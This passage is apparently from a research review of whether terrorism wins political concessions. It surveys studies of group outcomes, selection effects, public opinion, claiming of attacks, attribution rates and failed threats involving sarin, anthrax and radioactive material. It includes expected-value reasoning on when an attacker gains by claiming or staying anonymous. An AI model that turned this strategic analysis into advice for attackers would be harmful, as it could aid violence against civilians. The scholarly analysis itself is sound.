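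This is considerably better evidence than the 2006 table, but it has weaknesses. The classification is based only on victims from the target country, so al-Qaeda's campaign against the American military in Iraq counts as guerrilla warfare, even though the insurgents there killed many Iraqi civilians. A group may also turn to civilians because its demand is especially hard to grant or because it can't reach the enemy's soldiers, and its campaign might then have failed whomever it attacked. *Do Terrorists Win?* (2016) points out that most of the studies in this dispute also lack a comparison with similar groups that did not use terrorism.

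### How groups end

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), a RAND study, examined what had become of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006. Of the 268 that had ended, 43 percent did so mainly because they joined the political process, 40 percent because they lost key members to the police and intelligence services, 10 percent because they achieved their goals, and 7 percent because they lost to military force. Jones and Libicki used Aum Shinrikyo to illustrate policing.

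About 27 groups won, which is 10 percent of the 268 that ended and 4 percent of all 648. The 10 percent figure probably overstates the success rate, because it leaves out groups that had been fighting for decades without result. But victory is a narrow measure of success, since groups that turn to politics often get something in return. Jones and Libicki's example is the FMLN, the Salvadoran rebels who laid down their arms in 1992 under an agreement that shrank the army and let them become a legal party. Groups with narrow goals were the most likely to turn to politics, which fits Abrahms's finding about limited objectives.

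Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. None of the religious groups that had ended had won. Groups that took part in an insurgency won 25 percent of the time and reached a settlement nearly half the time.

The two studies measured different kinds of success, so their findings on group size don't necessarily conflict. Abrahms, who found that size made no difference, counted partial concessions, which a small group can win if the demand is easy enough to grant. Larger groups did better in Jones and Libicki's study, which counted outright victories, because taking over a country by force requires many people. Success may also have caused some of the difference in size, since Jones and Libicki measured each group at its peak and a group that is winning attracts recruits. Aum was about as large as some of the groups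 that won, but few of its members were fighters.

The review *The effectiveness of terrorism* finds similar results elsewhere. The RAND study and books by Audrey Kurth Cronin and Leonard Weinberg put the share of groups that achieved some or all of their aims at between 7 and 13 percent. Abrahms goes further in *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015), writing that hardly any of the thousands of groups since about 1970 won their demands by attacking civilians. Both can be true if most of the successful groups won by fighting soldiers, which is plausible because they were often large insurgent armies.

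### Reading aims from effects

Attacks on civilians hurt the target at least as much as attacks on soldiers, so if they do fail more often, the difference needs explaining. Abrahms takes his explanation from correspondent inference theory, which the social psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s and 1970s. According to the theory, people infer what someone wants from the effects of that person's actions. In Jones's example, a boy sees his mother close the door, notices that the room is quieter, and concludes that she wanted quiet. An action has high correspondence when observers infer its purpose directly from its effects.

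Abrahms argues that terrorism has very high correspondence, meaning that people infer the attackers' aims from the effects of the attacks. The immediate effects are dead civilians, widespread fear, economic damage and lost liberties, so people in the target country conclude that the attackers want to destroy their society. A concession then looks pointless, even if the attackers have asked only for a province, because people don't believe it would satisfy them.

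His first example is how Russian public opinion on Chechnya changed. During the war of 1994 to 1996, Russians preferred an independent Chechnya to continued fighting by two to one. In September 1999, three bombs in apartment buildings killed 229 people, and the government blamed Chechens. Nobody has definitively established who was responsible, but public opinion depended on whom Russians believed responsible. Afterwards, only 15 percent thought that the Chechens were fighting for independence, and the two-to-one majority had reversed. In a later poll, 71 percent still liked the idea of trading land for peace, but Russians had come to think that Chechens would not keep such a bargain. The reason they gave most often was the terrorist acts.

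The second example is the American response to September 11. Al-Qaeda had made fairly consistent demands about American policy in the Middle East and said little about American culture or elections. President Bush nevertheless said the attackers had revealed their true nature "in the nature of their attacks". When people were afraid to fly, he said the terrorists wanted to stop them flying, and when the economy faltered, he said they wanted to stop the economy. In one poll, only about a fifth of Americans agreed that unfair treatment of other countries might have motivated the attacks.

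The third example involved much less killing. Palestinians in the first intifada, the uprising that began in 1987, killed 20 Israeli civilians in about three years, and only 15 percent of their demonstrations were violent. Yet 80 percent of Israelis thought the Palestinians' methods were mainly violent, and 66 percent thought the uprising was directed against Israel's existence rather than its occupation of the West Bank and Gaza. Across political parties, Israelis who saw the methods as more violent were more likely to believe that the aim was to destroy Israel.

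These examples make the theory believable but test it only weakly. Abrahms chose cases that met five criteria, including that the target inferred a maximalist aim and that this inference discouraged concessions, so the cases could hardly contradict him. Each also has other possible explanations. Chechen fighters had invaded the neighbouring region of Dagestan a month before the apartment bombings, which gave Russians a separate reason to doubt that independence would satisfy them. Four years earlier, Chechen fighters had taken civilians hostage at Budyonnovsk, and Russia had made concessions afterwards. In Israel, people who already believed that Palestinians wanted to destroy the country may have been quicker to see their methods as violent. Several Palestinian groups also openly wanted to destroy it, so Israelis could have learned of that aim from what those groups said.

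### What a mass-casualty attack would communicate

Of the 28 groups in the 2006 study, only Aum had built its plans around mass-casualty weapons, so the counts provide almost no direct evidence about attacks with them. If the theory is right, a mass-casualty weapon should be an especially poor way to win a concession. When bombers attack a barracks, the choice of victims gives some clue that they want the soldiers gone. A nerve agent or a disease released in a city kills whoever happens to be there, so the survivors would have little basis for judging the attackers' aims except that they had killed a great many people like them.

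The anthrax letters offer a small piece of evidence. In October 2001, a reporter asked President Bush whether they were connected to the hijackings. He said he had no direct evidence, but that both sets of attacks were "motivated to disrupt Americans' way of life". He described the sender's motive without knowing who the sender was. The slogans in the letters may have influenced him, so he may not have been judging by the effects alone.

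People who decide that an attacker wants them dead will expect to suffer whether or not they comply, so a deadlier weapon gives them no more reason to concede. The extra deaths may even convince them that the attacker wants them dead.

An attacker can sometimes prevent this inference. Japan surrendered in August 1945 after two atomic bombs had killed mostly civilians. On a simple reading of the theory, its leaders should have concluded that the United States intended to exterminate the Japanese. But three weeks before the surrender, the Allies had published their terms and said they did not mean to destroy Japan as a nation, and Japan could negotiate with them through neutral governments. A secretive group has no comparable way to explain its aims.

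The theory also applies only to attackers whose aims people misunderstand. People who thought Aum wanted to kill outsiders were right, and Aum would have gained nothing by explaining its aims more clearly.

Abrahms suspects the impression may fade. Russians and Americans became more willing to reduce their governments' involvement in Chechnya and the Muslim world as time passed after the bombings in Russia and the September 11 attacks. An attacker with a single catastrophic weapon could in principle strike, wait for anger to subside, and then make a demand. But the target's fear of another attack would fade over the same months, leaving it no reason to comply.

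## Comparison groups and selection effects, 2010 to 2025

Abrahms's theory explains why attacking civilians might make a group fail. But many of the groups he counted were small, hunted and committed to destroying a state, and such a group would probably fail with any method. To find out whether terrorism itself causes the failure, researchers have to compare groups that used it with similar groups that did not. Several have tried since about 2010, and they disagree, though less than the titles of their articles suggest.

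### Why a low success rate is not enough

Suppose, using invented figures, that terrorism has no effect on whether a group succeeds. Weak groups with hard aims succeed 2 percent of the time, and strong groups with modest aims succeed 40 percent of the time, whether or not they use terrorism. If 90 out of 100 terrorist groups are weak and the rest are strong, about 6 will succeed. If only 30 out of 100 other groups are weak, about 29 will. Terrorism would appear to greatly reduce a group's chances, but the gap would come entirely from the different mix of weak and strong groups.

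In general,

observed gap = effect of terrorism + gap that would have existed anyway

In the example the observed gap is 23 percentage points, and all of it would have existed anyway. Selection effects produce gaps of this kind, and they can make terrorism look either worse or better than it is:

| Selection effect | What it does to the comparison | How terrorism looks |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sample from a government's current list | Groups that won before the list began are missing | Worse |
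| Researchers sample from a government's current list | Small groups that collapsed early are missing | Better |
| Winners lose the "terrorist" label | Successes move to the other column or disappear | Worse |
| Strong groups win quickly without terrorism | The comparison group fills up with easy victories | Worse |
| Groups that are already losing turn to terrorism | Terrorism gets the blame for earlier defeats | Worse |
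| Groups with hard aims choose terrorism | Terrorism gets the blame for the aims | Worse |
| Groups attack governments they expect to give in | Terrorism gets the credit for easy targets | Better |
| Governments concede before anyone attacks | Successful threats leave no campaign to count | Worse |

Most of these distortions make terrorism look less effective, but some are probably small. Abrahms took his groups from a government list, but few of the groups in Jones and Libicki's much broader sample won either, so the choice of list can't explain most of the failures.

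The objection that successful groups can lose the terrorist label is harder to dismiss. Slate (2015) cites the African National Congress, which bombed civilian targets in the 1980s and achieved essentially all of its goals when apartheid ended. Few people now think of it as a terrorist group, so a researcher could easily leave it out. Including it would raise terrorism's success rate but would not show that the bombs brought down apartheid, because strikes, mass protests and international sanctions also put pressure on the government.

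There is also direct evidence that a group's aims influence its tactics. *Extremism and Terrorism*, a study of rebel groups in civil wars, found that groups seeking to change a state's political ideology, or to transform the distribution of power between identity groups, were more likely to use terrorism or used more of it. Groups seeking secession were no more likely to use it than those seeking only autonomy. This supports the suspicion that some of the failures in Abrahms's tables were caused by the groups' aims rather than their tactics.

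### Rebels who bombed civilians and rebels who did not

The political scientist Page Fortna made the best-known comparison in *Do Terrorists Win?*, first published in 2015. She compared 104 rebel groups in civil wars, 24 of which had used high-casualty terrorism, meaning indiscriminate attacks that killed many civilians. According to Slate, none of the 24 won outright, while about 20 percent of the others did.

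If each of the 24 had the same 20 percent chance of winning, the chance that all of them would fail would be only about 1 in 200. That overstates the strength of the evidence, because groups still fighting have not yet had the chance to win, and wars involving terrorism lasted longer. The last year of a dataset can also matter. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, so a dataset ending before then would miss that victory.

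Terrorism did not help rebels get a compromise either. Slate reports that groups that use terrorism reach negotiated outcomes far less often than other rebels, and often get fewer concessions.

There are several possible explanations for the finding that these wars last longer. Terrorism may help a group survive, which its leaders may value even if they never win. It may also make governments unwilling to settle. Or the length of the war may explain the terrorism, because a group that fights for longer has more time to start bombing civilians.

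Fortna's study is a large improvement on a success rate alone, because every group in it was able to fight a civil war and had other tactics available. But she could not assign terrorism to groups at random. If the 24 groups that used terrorism were already in worse positions than the other 80, some of the gap in outcomes would have existed even if they had not used it.

### Whether weakness explains the failures

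If terrorism is a weapon of the weak, as many people say, weakness could explain both why groups choose terrorism and why they are then defeated. Fortna found only weak support for that premise in her 2015 data. She later tested it more thoroughly in *Is Terrorism Really a Weapon of the Weak?* (2023), using many measures of a group's strength and of its indiscriminate attacks on civilians. She summarises the results in *Is Terrorism a "Weapon of the Weak"?*, which covers all rebel groups from 1970 to 2013.

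None of the measures of weakness had a consistent, statistically significant relationship with terrorism. Groups with less fighting capacity or no territory did not use it more. The Tamil Tigers, the only recent rebel group with both air and naval forces, were notorious for terrorism. The few rebel groups that were at least as strong as their governments seemed to use it less, with exceptions such as al-Shabaab in Somalia. In ethnic conflicts, groups with less popular support killed more people through terrorism but were no more likely to use it at all.

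The most important result here is Fortna's finding that groups on the verge of defeat may be less likely than other groups to use terrorism. If so, the worry that terrorism looks ineffective because losing groups turn to it is mostly unfounded, at least for civil wars.

Her sample can't settle the matter for smaller groups, though, because it excludes those too weak to fight a civil war, such as a dozen people in a rented flat. Terrorism could be unrelated to strength among rebel armies and still be the only political violence open to far weaker groups. Groups can also differ in ways that are hard to measure, such as their leaders' judgement, and a leader who orders the bombing of a market may make other bad decisions too.

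### Attacks that led to talks

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from African civil wars. Thomas's *Rewarding Bad Behavior* tracked 106 rebel groups month by month from 1989 to 2010, recording what each group demanded and what its government offered. Forty-five of the groups had used terrorism. Thomas compared the number of successful domestic attacks in a month, taken from the Global Terrorism Database, with what happened the following month.

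More attacks went with more talks, even after she allowed for the group's strength, the number of deaths in the war, outside mediation and several other factors. Each additional attack raised the odds of formal negotiations by about 16 percent:

odds after n attacks = odds after none × e^(0.146n)

An otherwise average group had about a 30 percent chance of talks after a month with no attacks. Six attacks in a month multiplied the odds by 2.4, raising the chance to about 50 percent, the same as for rebels who were stronger than their government. After 20 attacks the chance was about 88 percent, but that estimate is uncertain because few groups ever carried out that many in a month.

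Groups that had carried out ten attacks also won substantial or complete concessions at almost twice the rate of groups that had carried out none. In a stricter test that left out concessions on security, supplies and procedure, Thomas estimated that ten attacks still raised the rate of political concessions by a little over half.

Using the previous month's attacks makes it less likely that the talks caused the attacks, but does not rule it out. Rebels who expect negotiations may attack first to strengthen their position. Rebels who are gaining ground may also carry out more attacks of every kind, and the government may be responding to their advance. Thomas's controls don't give each group its own baseline, so some of the relationship between attacks and talks may reflect lasting differences between groups.

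Her results are mostly compatible with Fortna's because the two measured different outcomes. A government may meet rebels many times during a long war and concede several points without signing a settlement. About a third of the groups had explicitly demanded negotiations, so for them an invitation to talk was a gain, though far short of power. Kalin, Pearson and Lounsbery, in *Reputation and Restraint*, call the evidence on terrorism's effectiveness mixed at best, and attribute the disagreement mainly to different ideas of success.

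Thomas and Fortna also counted different kinds of violence. The database that Thomas used includes assassinations, kidnappings and attacks on government buildings, whereas Fortna focused on indiscriminate killing. The difference matters because Thomas argues that terrorism works when rebels choose their victims, for instance by killing local politicians or known government supporters. Other civilians then see that the state cannot protect them and that cooperating with it is dangerous, so they shift their support to the rebels. She accepts that indiscriminate terrorism can backfire. An attacker whose weapon kills everyone in a district cannot single out government supporters as a warning to others.

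### What attacks did to Israeli opinion

Whole countries or wars are hard to compare because they differ in so many ways. Gould and Klor (2010), in *Does Terrorism Work?*, avoided this problem by studying one conflict. They used surveys of Jewish Israelis living outside the West Bank and Gaza, taken before six parliamentary elections between 1988 and 2006. They compared how opinion changed across 18 districts that had suffered different numbers of attacks, which is a version of the difference-in-differences method that Montalvo used for Madrid.

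Attacks in a district made its residents more willing to give up territory and accept a Palestinian state. Residents also became less likely to call themselves right-wing and more likely to view Arabs favourably. This last result is a serious problem for Abrahms's theory, since people who infer that their attackers want to destroy them should not come to like the attackers' community more.

The same attacks also led Israelis to vote more for right-wing parties. Gould and Klor argue that the parties had moved to the left, so a voter could become more willing to compromise and still switch to a right-wing one. Someone who looked only at election results would have concluded that terrorism hardened opinion.

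Above a certain level of violence, the effect reversed and further attacks made people less willing to compromise. Attacks were spread thinly enough to stay below that level everywhere except in Jerusalem before the 2003 election, so the evidence for the reversal depends heavily on that one case.

The method measures the local effect of attacks relative to the rest of the country, so it can miss a national backlash. Attacks in Tel Aviv also influence people in Haifa. Suppose a wave of attacks makes people in the worst-hit districts 6 points less willing to compromise and other Israelis 10 points less willing. The comparison would show that attacks increased willingness by 4 points. The share of respondents willing to make territorial concessions did rise from 38 percent in 1988 to 56 percent in 2006, which is some evidence against a large national backlash. But the wording of the question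 changed during those years, and much else happened, including the Oslo peace process.

Changing public opinion is also only one step towards changing policy. In 2006, more than half of the respondents favoured exchanging territory for peace, but the Palestinians still had no state. The study makes it hard to argue that killing civilians always hardens the public, but it does not show that the attackers achieved their political goals.

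### Terrorism on behalf of someone else

Even if a terrorist group fails, the people who funded or hid it may gain something. Coe, Schram and Yoo (2025), in *Terrorism Works, for its Supporters*, treat a terrorist group as an instrument of its supporters, much as an army is an instrument of a government. They argue that the group's own manifesto is the wrong standard for judging its success, just as one infantry division's objectives are the wrong standard for judging a war.

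The paper develops its argument with a model of a government, a terrorist group, and supporters whose aims lie between those of the other two. The government sets a policy, the supporters decide how much to help the group, and the group decides whether to attack. An attack hurts all three and carries a small risk that the group will overthrow the government and impose its own policy. The supporters cannot credibly threaten to fund a war until the group wins, but they can credibly threaten to support the group for a while if the government withholds a modest concession, and to stop once the government gives way.

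The government keeps the concession in place if

A + P × L ≥ (1 − P) × G

where A is the cost of suffering an attack, P is the chance that the group wins, L is the government's loss if it does, and G is what the government would gain by withdrawing the concession. Suppose A is 20, G is 30 and P is 1 percent. If a fairly moderate group would inflict a loss of 200 by taking power, the left side comes to 22 and the right to almost 30, so the government withdraws the concession. If an extreme group would inflict a loss of 1,700, the left side rises to 37 and the government leaves the concession alone.

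Supporters may therefore prefer a group more extreme than themselves, even one whose victory they would hate. Coe and colleagues compare this to nuclear brinkmanship, in which one side raises the risk of an outcome that both want to avoid. In the basic version of the model, no one attacks, because the government foresees the outcome and concedes first. Real governments know less than the one in the model, but if some do concede in advance, the data omit successes that terrorists achieved without attacking.

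The theory's test cases were Hamas and the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland. Both groups had supporters with more moderate aims than their own. In a poll during the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, only 21 percent of Palestinians named Palestinian rule over both peoples as their first preference. In Northern Ireland, 46 percent of Catholics called British withdrawal an essential part of a peace agreement, while 70 percent said the same of police reform.

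When governments made concessions that suited these supporters, violence fell. Israeli deaths averaged 43 a year during the peace process of the 1990s, rose to 190 during the intifada, and dropped to 51 in 2005, when Israel withdrew from Gaza. Palestinian support for attacks on Israeli civilians rose from 29 percent to 53 percent, then fell to 41 percent. Republican groups in Northern Ireland killed about 60 people a year before 1994 and fewer than ten a year after the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. The agreement met most of the demands that Catholics considered essential but left Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom.

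Supporters also seem to have thought about violence roughly as the theory requires. In September 2005, 57 percent of Palestinians named attacks as the most important reason for Israel's withdrawal from Gaza. Most also opposed further attacks from Gaza once the withdrawal was complete, and 86 percent expected Israel to reoccupy the strip or launch a big military operation there if rocket fire continued.

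This is good evidence of what supporters believed, but weaker evidence that they were right. Coe and colleagues chose the two cases because polls were available, and they measured approval of violence rather than money or shelter. The timing in Northern Ireland is also a problem, because the IRA called its first ceasefire four years before the agreement, although it may have expected concessions. Coe and colleagues do not claim that the concessions were worth what the supporters suffered. Their evidence on Hamas ends in 2006, long before the group's attack of October 2023 and the war that devastated Gaza.

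A mass-casualty attacker could rarely benefit in this way, because the government needs to be able to satisfy people outside the group who can then stop the violence. Aum's money and labour came from its own members, and whoever sent the anthrax letters apparently had no supporters.

### Terrorists who may not be trying to win

All these studies assume that somebody in or behind the group is pursuing a political goal. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, rejects that assumption in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, arguing that terrorism is mainly a way of socialising and gaining status. The essay builds on a 2008 article by Abrahms about behaviour that makes little sense as political strategy. Groups turn down compromises that offer significant concessions. They change their own platforms, fight rivals with identical platforms more than they fight their shared enemy, and carry on after years of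 failure or after the original grievance has gone.

Research on recruits supports the same conclusion. Many join through friends and relatives, and find in the group a sense of belonging that they lacked. Money was not the attraction, at least in al-Qaeda in Iraq, whose financial records RAND analysed. Its members gave up at least half of their lifetime income, even counting the group's payments to the families of dead and imprisoned fighters.

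Gwern also argues that attacks are so cheap, and known ways of doing great damage so numerous, that determined groups ought to attack far more often than they do. This argument is less convincing, because materials are only a small part of the cost. Al-Qaeda in Iraq spent most of its money on people, and its regional headquarters sent local branches about $2,700 for each additional attack. Secrecy, arrests and a shortage of reliable members also limit groups, as Aum's history shows.

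A recruit's motive also doesn't settle what the organization is for. People join armies for pay, friendship and status, and governments still use armies to win wars. Coe and colleagues make this comparison, and in their model terrorists fight for a cause they will probably lose partly because supporters admire them. Gwern's account fits small, isolated groups better than it fits Hezbollah, which stopped most of its attacks after Israel left southern Lebanon.

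If Gwern is even partly right, though, the failure rates are a poor guide to what a determined strategist could achieve. A group that exists mainly for companionship will do badly at politics whatever methods it uses, so its failures belong to the part of the gap in success rates that would have existed anyway.

### The few users of mass-casualty weapons

The same problems are far worse for attackers with chemical and biological weapons, because there have been so few such attackers. The main cases are the Oregon sect, Aum and the anthrax mailer, and none achieved a political goal, leaving aside the vaccine programme rescued after the anthrax letters. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all three would still fail one time in eight. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, three failures rule out only success rates above about 63 percent.

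The three attackers were also unusual. Two were religious sects that obeyed a guru or a small circle around him, and the third was probably a troubled scientist working alone. None had a political programme that many people might have supported, or experience of bargaining with a government over concessions it could make. Islamic State used chlorine and mustard agent in Iraq and Syria, but it fought mostly with ordinary weapons, so its victories and defeats are weak evidence about the effectiveness of either chemical.

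Aum shows why a comparison group matters. It won no seats in the 1990 election, when Asahara was still seeking power peacefully, so its chance of governing Japan was close to zero before it made any sarin. Its failure to govern afterwards therefore can't show that sarin reduced that chance. Its losses after the Tokyo attack are better evidence of the harm to its goals. Before the attack, Aum had thousands of members, legal recognition and a great deal of property, and it might have kept much of this for years if it had stopped killing people.

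Groups with a better grasp of politics may have chosen to avoid mass-casualty weapons. A movement that depends on donations, hiding places and future voters has a lot to lose from an attack that horrifies its own side. If that is why they abstained, those who used the weapons disproportionately had poor political judgement, and their record understates what a capable strategist could do. But the abstention would also be evidence that capable strategists saw little political use in the weapons. Other groups, such as al-Qaeda, wanted these weapons but failed to get any that worked on a large scale.

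*Weapons of the weak* (2025) examined guerrilla firepower from 1800 to 2005 and found that deadlier small arms improved insurgents' prospects of strategic success by making hit-and-run attacks more effective. A guerrilla with a rifle can choose a target, and repeated attacks on soldiers can wear down the force keeping the rebels from power. Thomas's argument also depends on choosing victims, and Gould and Klor found gains only below a certain level of violence. A mass-casualty weapon gives its user less control over who dies and how many. This is a reason to expect it to coerce less effectively, but it is an extrapolation, because none of these studies measured a campaign built around such a weapon.

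## Claiming an attack, staying anonymous and making a threat believed

A group with a mass-casualty weapon could avoid killing indiscriminately by only threatening to use it. Schelling's *Thinking about Nuclear Terrorism* (1982) treated a terrorist group's nuclear weapon as more useful for making threats than for carrying out an attack. But to collect a concession, an attacker must give the government some way to recognise it, and the government can then also go after it.

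### A bomb too valuable to explode

Schelling expected the question to become practical soon. His article opened by predicting that some non-state organization might acquire a few nuclear weapons in the 1980s or, if not then, in the 1990s. In a 2011 post that Farley quotes in *Nuclear Terrorism*, Schelling conceded that no group seemed to have acquired one and that this needed explaining.

In an essay on the sixty years since Hiroshima, Schelling (2005) explained why he expected terrorists with a nuclear bomb to show restraint. Building one would take at least six highly qualified scientists, and many technicians, working in seclusion for weeks or months. They would have little to talk about except what the weapon was for, and he thought they would decide it was best used for influence. A group that could prove it had a bomb without setting it off would gain something like the status of a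 nation. It could threaten a military target, and if the threat worked, it would still have the bomb. The 2011 post reproduced in *Schelling on nuclear terrorism* (2011) adds that the builders would have thought about strategy for longer than any head of government, and that exploding the bomb over a city would "waste" it.

Aum does not fit this argument well. Its scientists spent years in seclusion making weapons for a leader who wanted to rule Japan, and none of them is known to have suggested using the weapons to bargain. But Schelling had in mind people who could argue freely, whereas Aum locked up or killed its doubters. Sarin also gave the sect much less bargaining power than a nuclear bomb would have.

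Schelling himself wrote, in an earlier essay quoted in *Schelling on Who Will Have the Bomb?*, that such a threat might be "as diplomatically unwieldy as it is enormous". Suppose a group demanded that a government withdraw troops. It would have to keep the bomb hidden until the last soldier left, and then convince the government that no second demand would follow. Keeping the bomb after that would leave the government in as much danger as before, but giving it up would leave the group's members with no protection from arrest. Deterring a government from acting is easier, but that mainly helps a group that already has something to protect.

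### How many attacks go unclaimed

Most terrorist attacks go unclaimed. According to Small Wars Journal's *Claimed or Unclaimed* (2026), groups claimed about 60 percent of attacks in the 1970s and fewer than 15 percent in the 1990s. From 2018 to 2022 the share was between 8 and 13 percent a year. It then rose sharply, largely because Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis in Yemen and allied militias claimed attacks after October 2023. Some of the long decline may reflect better records of small attacks that nobody would have bothered to claim.

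Claims can also be false. *Lying About Terrorism* (Kearns, Conlon and Young, 2014) notes that more than half of attacks have no credible claim, and describes four kinds of lie. A group may claim an attack it did not carry out, blame a rival for its own attack, blame a rival for an attack that the accusing group did not commit, or attack and say nothing (American University, 2014). A weak group might make a false claim to look dangerous. These lies also make coercion harder for groups whose claims are true, because a government that receives three claims for one bomb does not know whose demand to consider. The IRA dealt with this by using code words that newspapers and police could recognise.

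Groups differ widely in how often they claim their attacks. The Baloch Liberation Front, which wants independence from Pakistan, claimed 95 percent of its attacks, while al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula claimed 29 percent. Small Wars Journal suggests that groups with concrete territorial aims have more reason to identify themselves. That would make sense for a group trying to coerce a government, which cannot cede territory to a group it cannot identify. But the journal's other figures fit this idea poorly. Between 2021 and 2024, ethnonationalist groups claimed only 20 percent of their attacks, compared with 30 percent for jihadists and 77 percent for anarchists, whose aims are far from a limited territorial demand.

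Many claims of responsibility may be aimed at supporters more than at governments. Hoffman (2010), in *Voice and silence*, argues that where several groups are active, people who approve of an attack cannot tell whom to reward unless a group claims it, so groups claim their attacks to win that support. The evidence for this is mixed. Abrahms and Conrad (2016), in *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming*, tested it worldwide with four versions of their analysis. Competition between groups was associated with more claims in one version, fewer in another, and no clear difference in the other two.

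### Why leaders disown attacks on civilians

Abrahms and Conrad found that, from 1977 to 2011, groups claimed 16 percent of attacks on military and government targets (1,115 of 6,778) and 12 percent of attacks on civilians (1,758 of 15,181). After allowing for country, period, number of deaths and type of attack, they estimated that groups were 29 percent less likely to claim an attack on civilians. The effect shrank when they also accounted for each group's size, ideology and foreign sponsorship, and in one version of the analysis it was only marginally significant.

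The gap was wider for the Taliban, who between 2001 and 2011 claimed 42 percent of their attacks on military and government targets and 27 percent of those on civilians. Their code of conduct required fighters to avoid killing civilians. When attackers struck a Red Cross office in Jalalabad in May 2013, the leadership said it had not carried out the attack and did not approve of it.

Abrahms and Conrad attribute the pattern to a conflict of interest inside the group. Leaders have usually fought longer and have seen attacks on civilians harden the enemy and drive away supporters. New recruits have less experience and fewer resources, so they choose easy targets, and they may gain status among their friends by killing. Leaders in hiding cannot supervise them closely. When a recruit bombs a market, the leader can still limit the damage by not claiming the attack, and has a personal reason to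 do so, because retaliation falls disproportionately on leaders. In private letters that American forces found in bin Laden's compound in 2011, al-Qaeda's leaders complained to one another that killing Muslim civilians was ruining the organization's name, which suggests that leaders' public regret over dead civilians is not just propaganda.

This explanation is probably right about some groups, but the figures cannot establish it. They show that leaders more often keep quiet about attacks that kill civilians, but leaders might also do this after ordering the killing. Abrahms and Conrad mention the unclaimed 2008 assault on Mumbai, which killed about 160 people. Handlers in Pakistan directed the gunmen by telephone throughout, so they were not disobeying orders.

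It is unclear whether leaders would be more willing to claim a much deadlier attack. Abrahms and Conrad found that the death toll made no difference to whether groups claimed attacks on civilians, but Kearns (2021), in *When to Take Credit for Terrorism?*, found that claims became more common as civilian deaths rose. Few of the attacks in either study came close to the death toll that governments fear from a mass-casualty weapon.

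### Attackers whom investigators identify anyway

Keeping quiet protects an attacker only if nobody works out who it was. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, studied how often that happens. They wanted to know whether a state could pass a nuclear weapon to a terrorist group and escape the blame, and since no group has ever carried out a nuclear attack, they used the record of ordinary ones. Their data covered more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?*

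The deadlier the attack, the more often the attacker became known. The rate was 40 percent for attacks that killed no more than four people and 73 percent for those that killed more than 100. For attacks that killed at least ten people on the soil of the United States or a major ally, it was 97 percent (36 of 37). Lieber and Press think this is because governments search much harder after a terrible attack. The United States had firmly attributed September 11 to al-Qaeda well before the group admitted it. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, credits most identifications to intercepted calls, informants, tips from allies and routine detective work, and puts much less weight on laboratory tests of the weapon.

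Thirty-six out of 37 is a high rate, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 88 percent. More seriously, the headline rates overstate how often anonymity fails, because they do not separate attackers whom investigators traced from those who announced themselves. Kearns found that attributions became less common as civilian deaths rose, perhaps partly because groups claimed more of those attacks, leaving fewer for anyone else to attribute.

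Reviewers mostly accepted the argument about states but doubted how far it extends. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, noted that it assumes the nuclear material came from a government, not from a renegade such as the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) considered terrorists more likely to steal nuclear material than to be given it by a state. If they stole it, there would be no sponsor to punish.

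The 97 percent figure doesn't cover attacks like the anthrax letters, which fall outside the 37 cases because they killed only five people. The FBI needed almost seven years to prepare charges and never proved its case in court. Investigators use intercepts and informants to catch people who talk to each other, but a person acting alone may not talk to anyone. An attacker who uses a biological agent can also be far away before the first victim feels ill.

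The chance of being traced changes what an attacker gains by keeping quiet. Let a be the chance that investigators identify the attacker without a claim, R the harm that retaliation would do, V the value of the concession, and s the chance that a claim with a demand attached will win it. If a claim makes identification certain, and an anonymous attacker can win nothing, then claiming is the better choice when

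s × V > (1 − a) × R

Suppose a group values a concession at 100, would lose 50 from retaliation, and has a 10 percent chance of winning the concession by claiming the attack. Claiming then brings an expected gain of 10. Let a be the chance that the group is identified without a claim. If a is 40 percent, as it was for the smallest attacks, claiming adds 30 to the expected loss from retaliation, so the group should stay silent. If a is 97 percent, claiming adds only 1.5, so the group may as well claim the attack.

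With these figures, though, a group that wanted only the concession should not have attacked, because it would be risking 50 for an expected gain of 10. Claiming the attack adds little risk when identification is nearly certain, but only because the attacker already expects to be punished for the attack. The formula also leaves out the group's own supporters, who might reward a claim or be disgusted by it.

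### Four failures to make a threat

An attacker who wants to coerce a target needs a demand, a name the target can attach to it, proof of capability, and a believable promise to stop. Attackers with chemical, biological or radioactive material have tended to lack several of these.

Aum had a weapon that clearly worked, and it tried hard to hide this. In January 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of sarin near its compound, the sect accused the head of a local fertiliser company of gassing its members. The night before the subway attack, followers threw a firebomb at Aum's own Tokyo headquarters to make the sect look like a victim. These deceptions made sense for a group that wanted to divert the police, but they meant Aum could not use its sarin to bargain.

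The anthrax letters proved that the sender had anthrax, but they contained no demand or name. The mailer apparently stopped after two batches. Officials did not know who the mailer was or why the letters had stopped, so they could not treat the pause as a sign of good faith, and people stayed afraid of their post.

In November 1995, five months after the hostage-taking at Budyonnovsk, Shamil Basayev told the Russian television company NTV where to find a container of radioactive caesium in Moscow's Izmailovsky Park, and said he had more. A camera crew found the container, which had harmed nobody, and officials played down the danger. Russians knew who Basayev was and that he wanted Russian troops out of Chechnya. He had shown that his people could bring radioactive material into the capital, but not that they could kill many people with it.

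Russia made no visible concession. At Budyonnovsk, the same commander had won a ceasefire from the same government with much the same demand, but he held hostages whom he could visibly release. With the caesium, Russian officials could doubt the harm and could not check that a concession would end the threat. The comparison is imperfect because a government that has publicly given way once may be more reluctant to do it again.

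In an interview published on 10 November 2001, bin Laden said that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent and might use them if the United States used such weapons against it. Some officials had reason to take this seriously. MIT Technology Review's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Nuclear Terrorism* describes an intelligence report from the previous month that al-Qaeda already held a nuclear bomb. But bin Laden gave no proof, and the American campaign in Afghanistan continued, with Kabul falling three days after the interview appeared.

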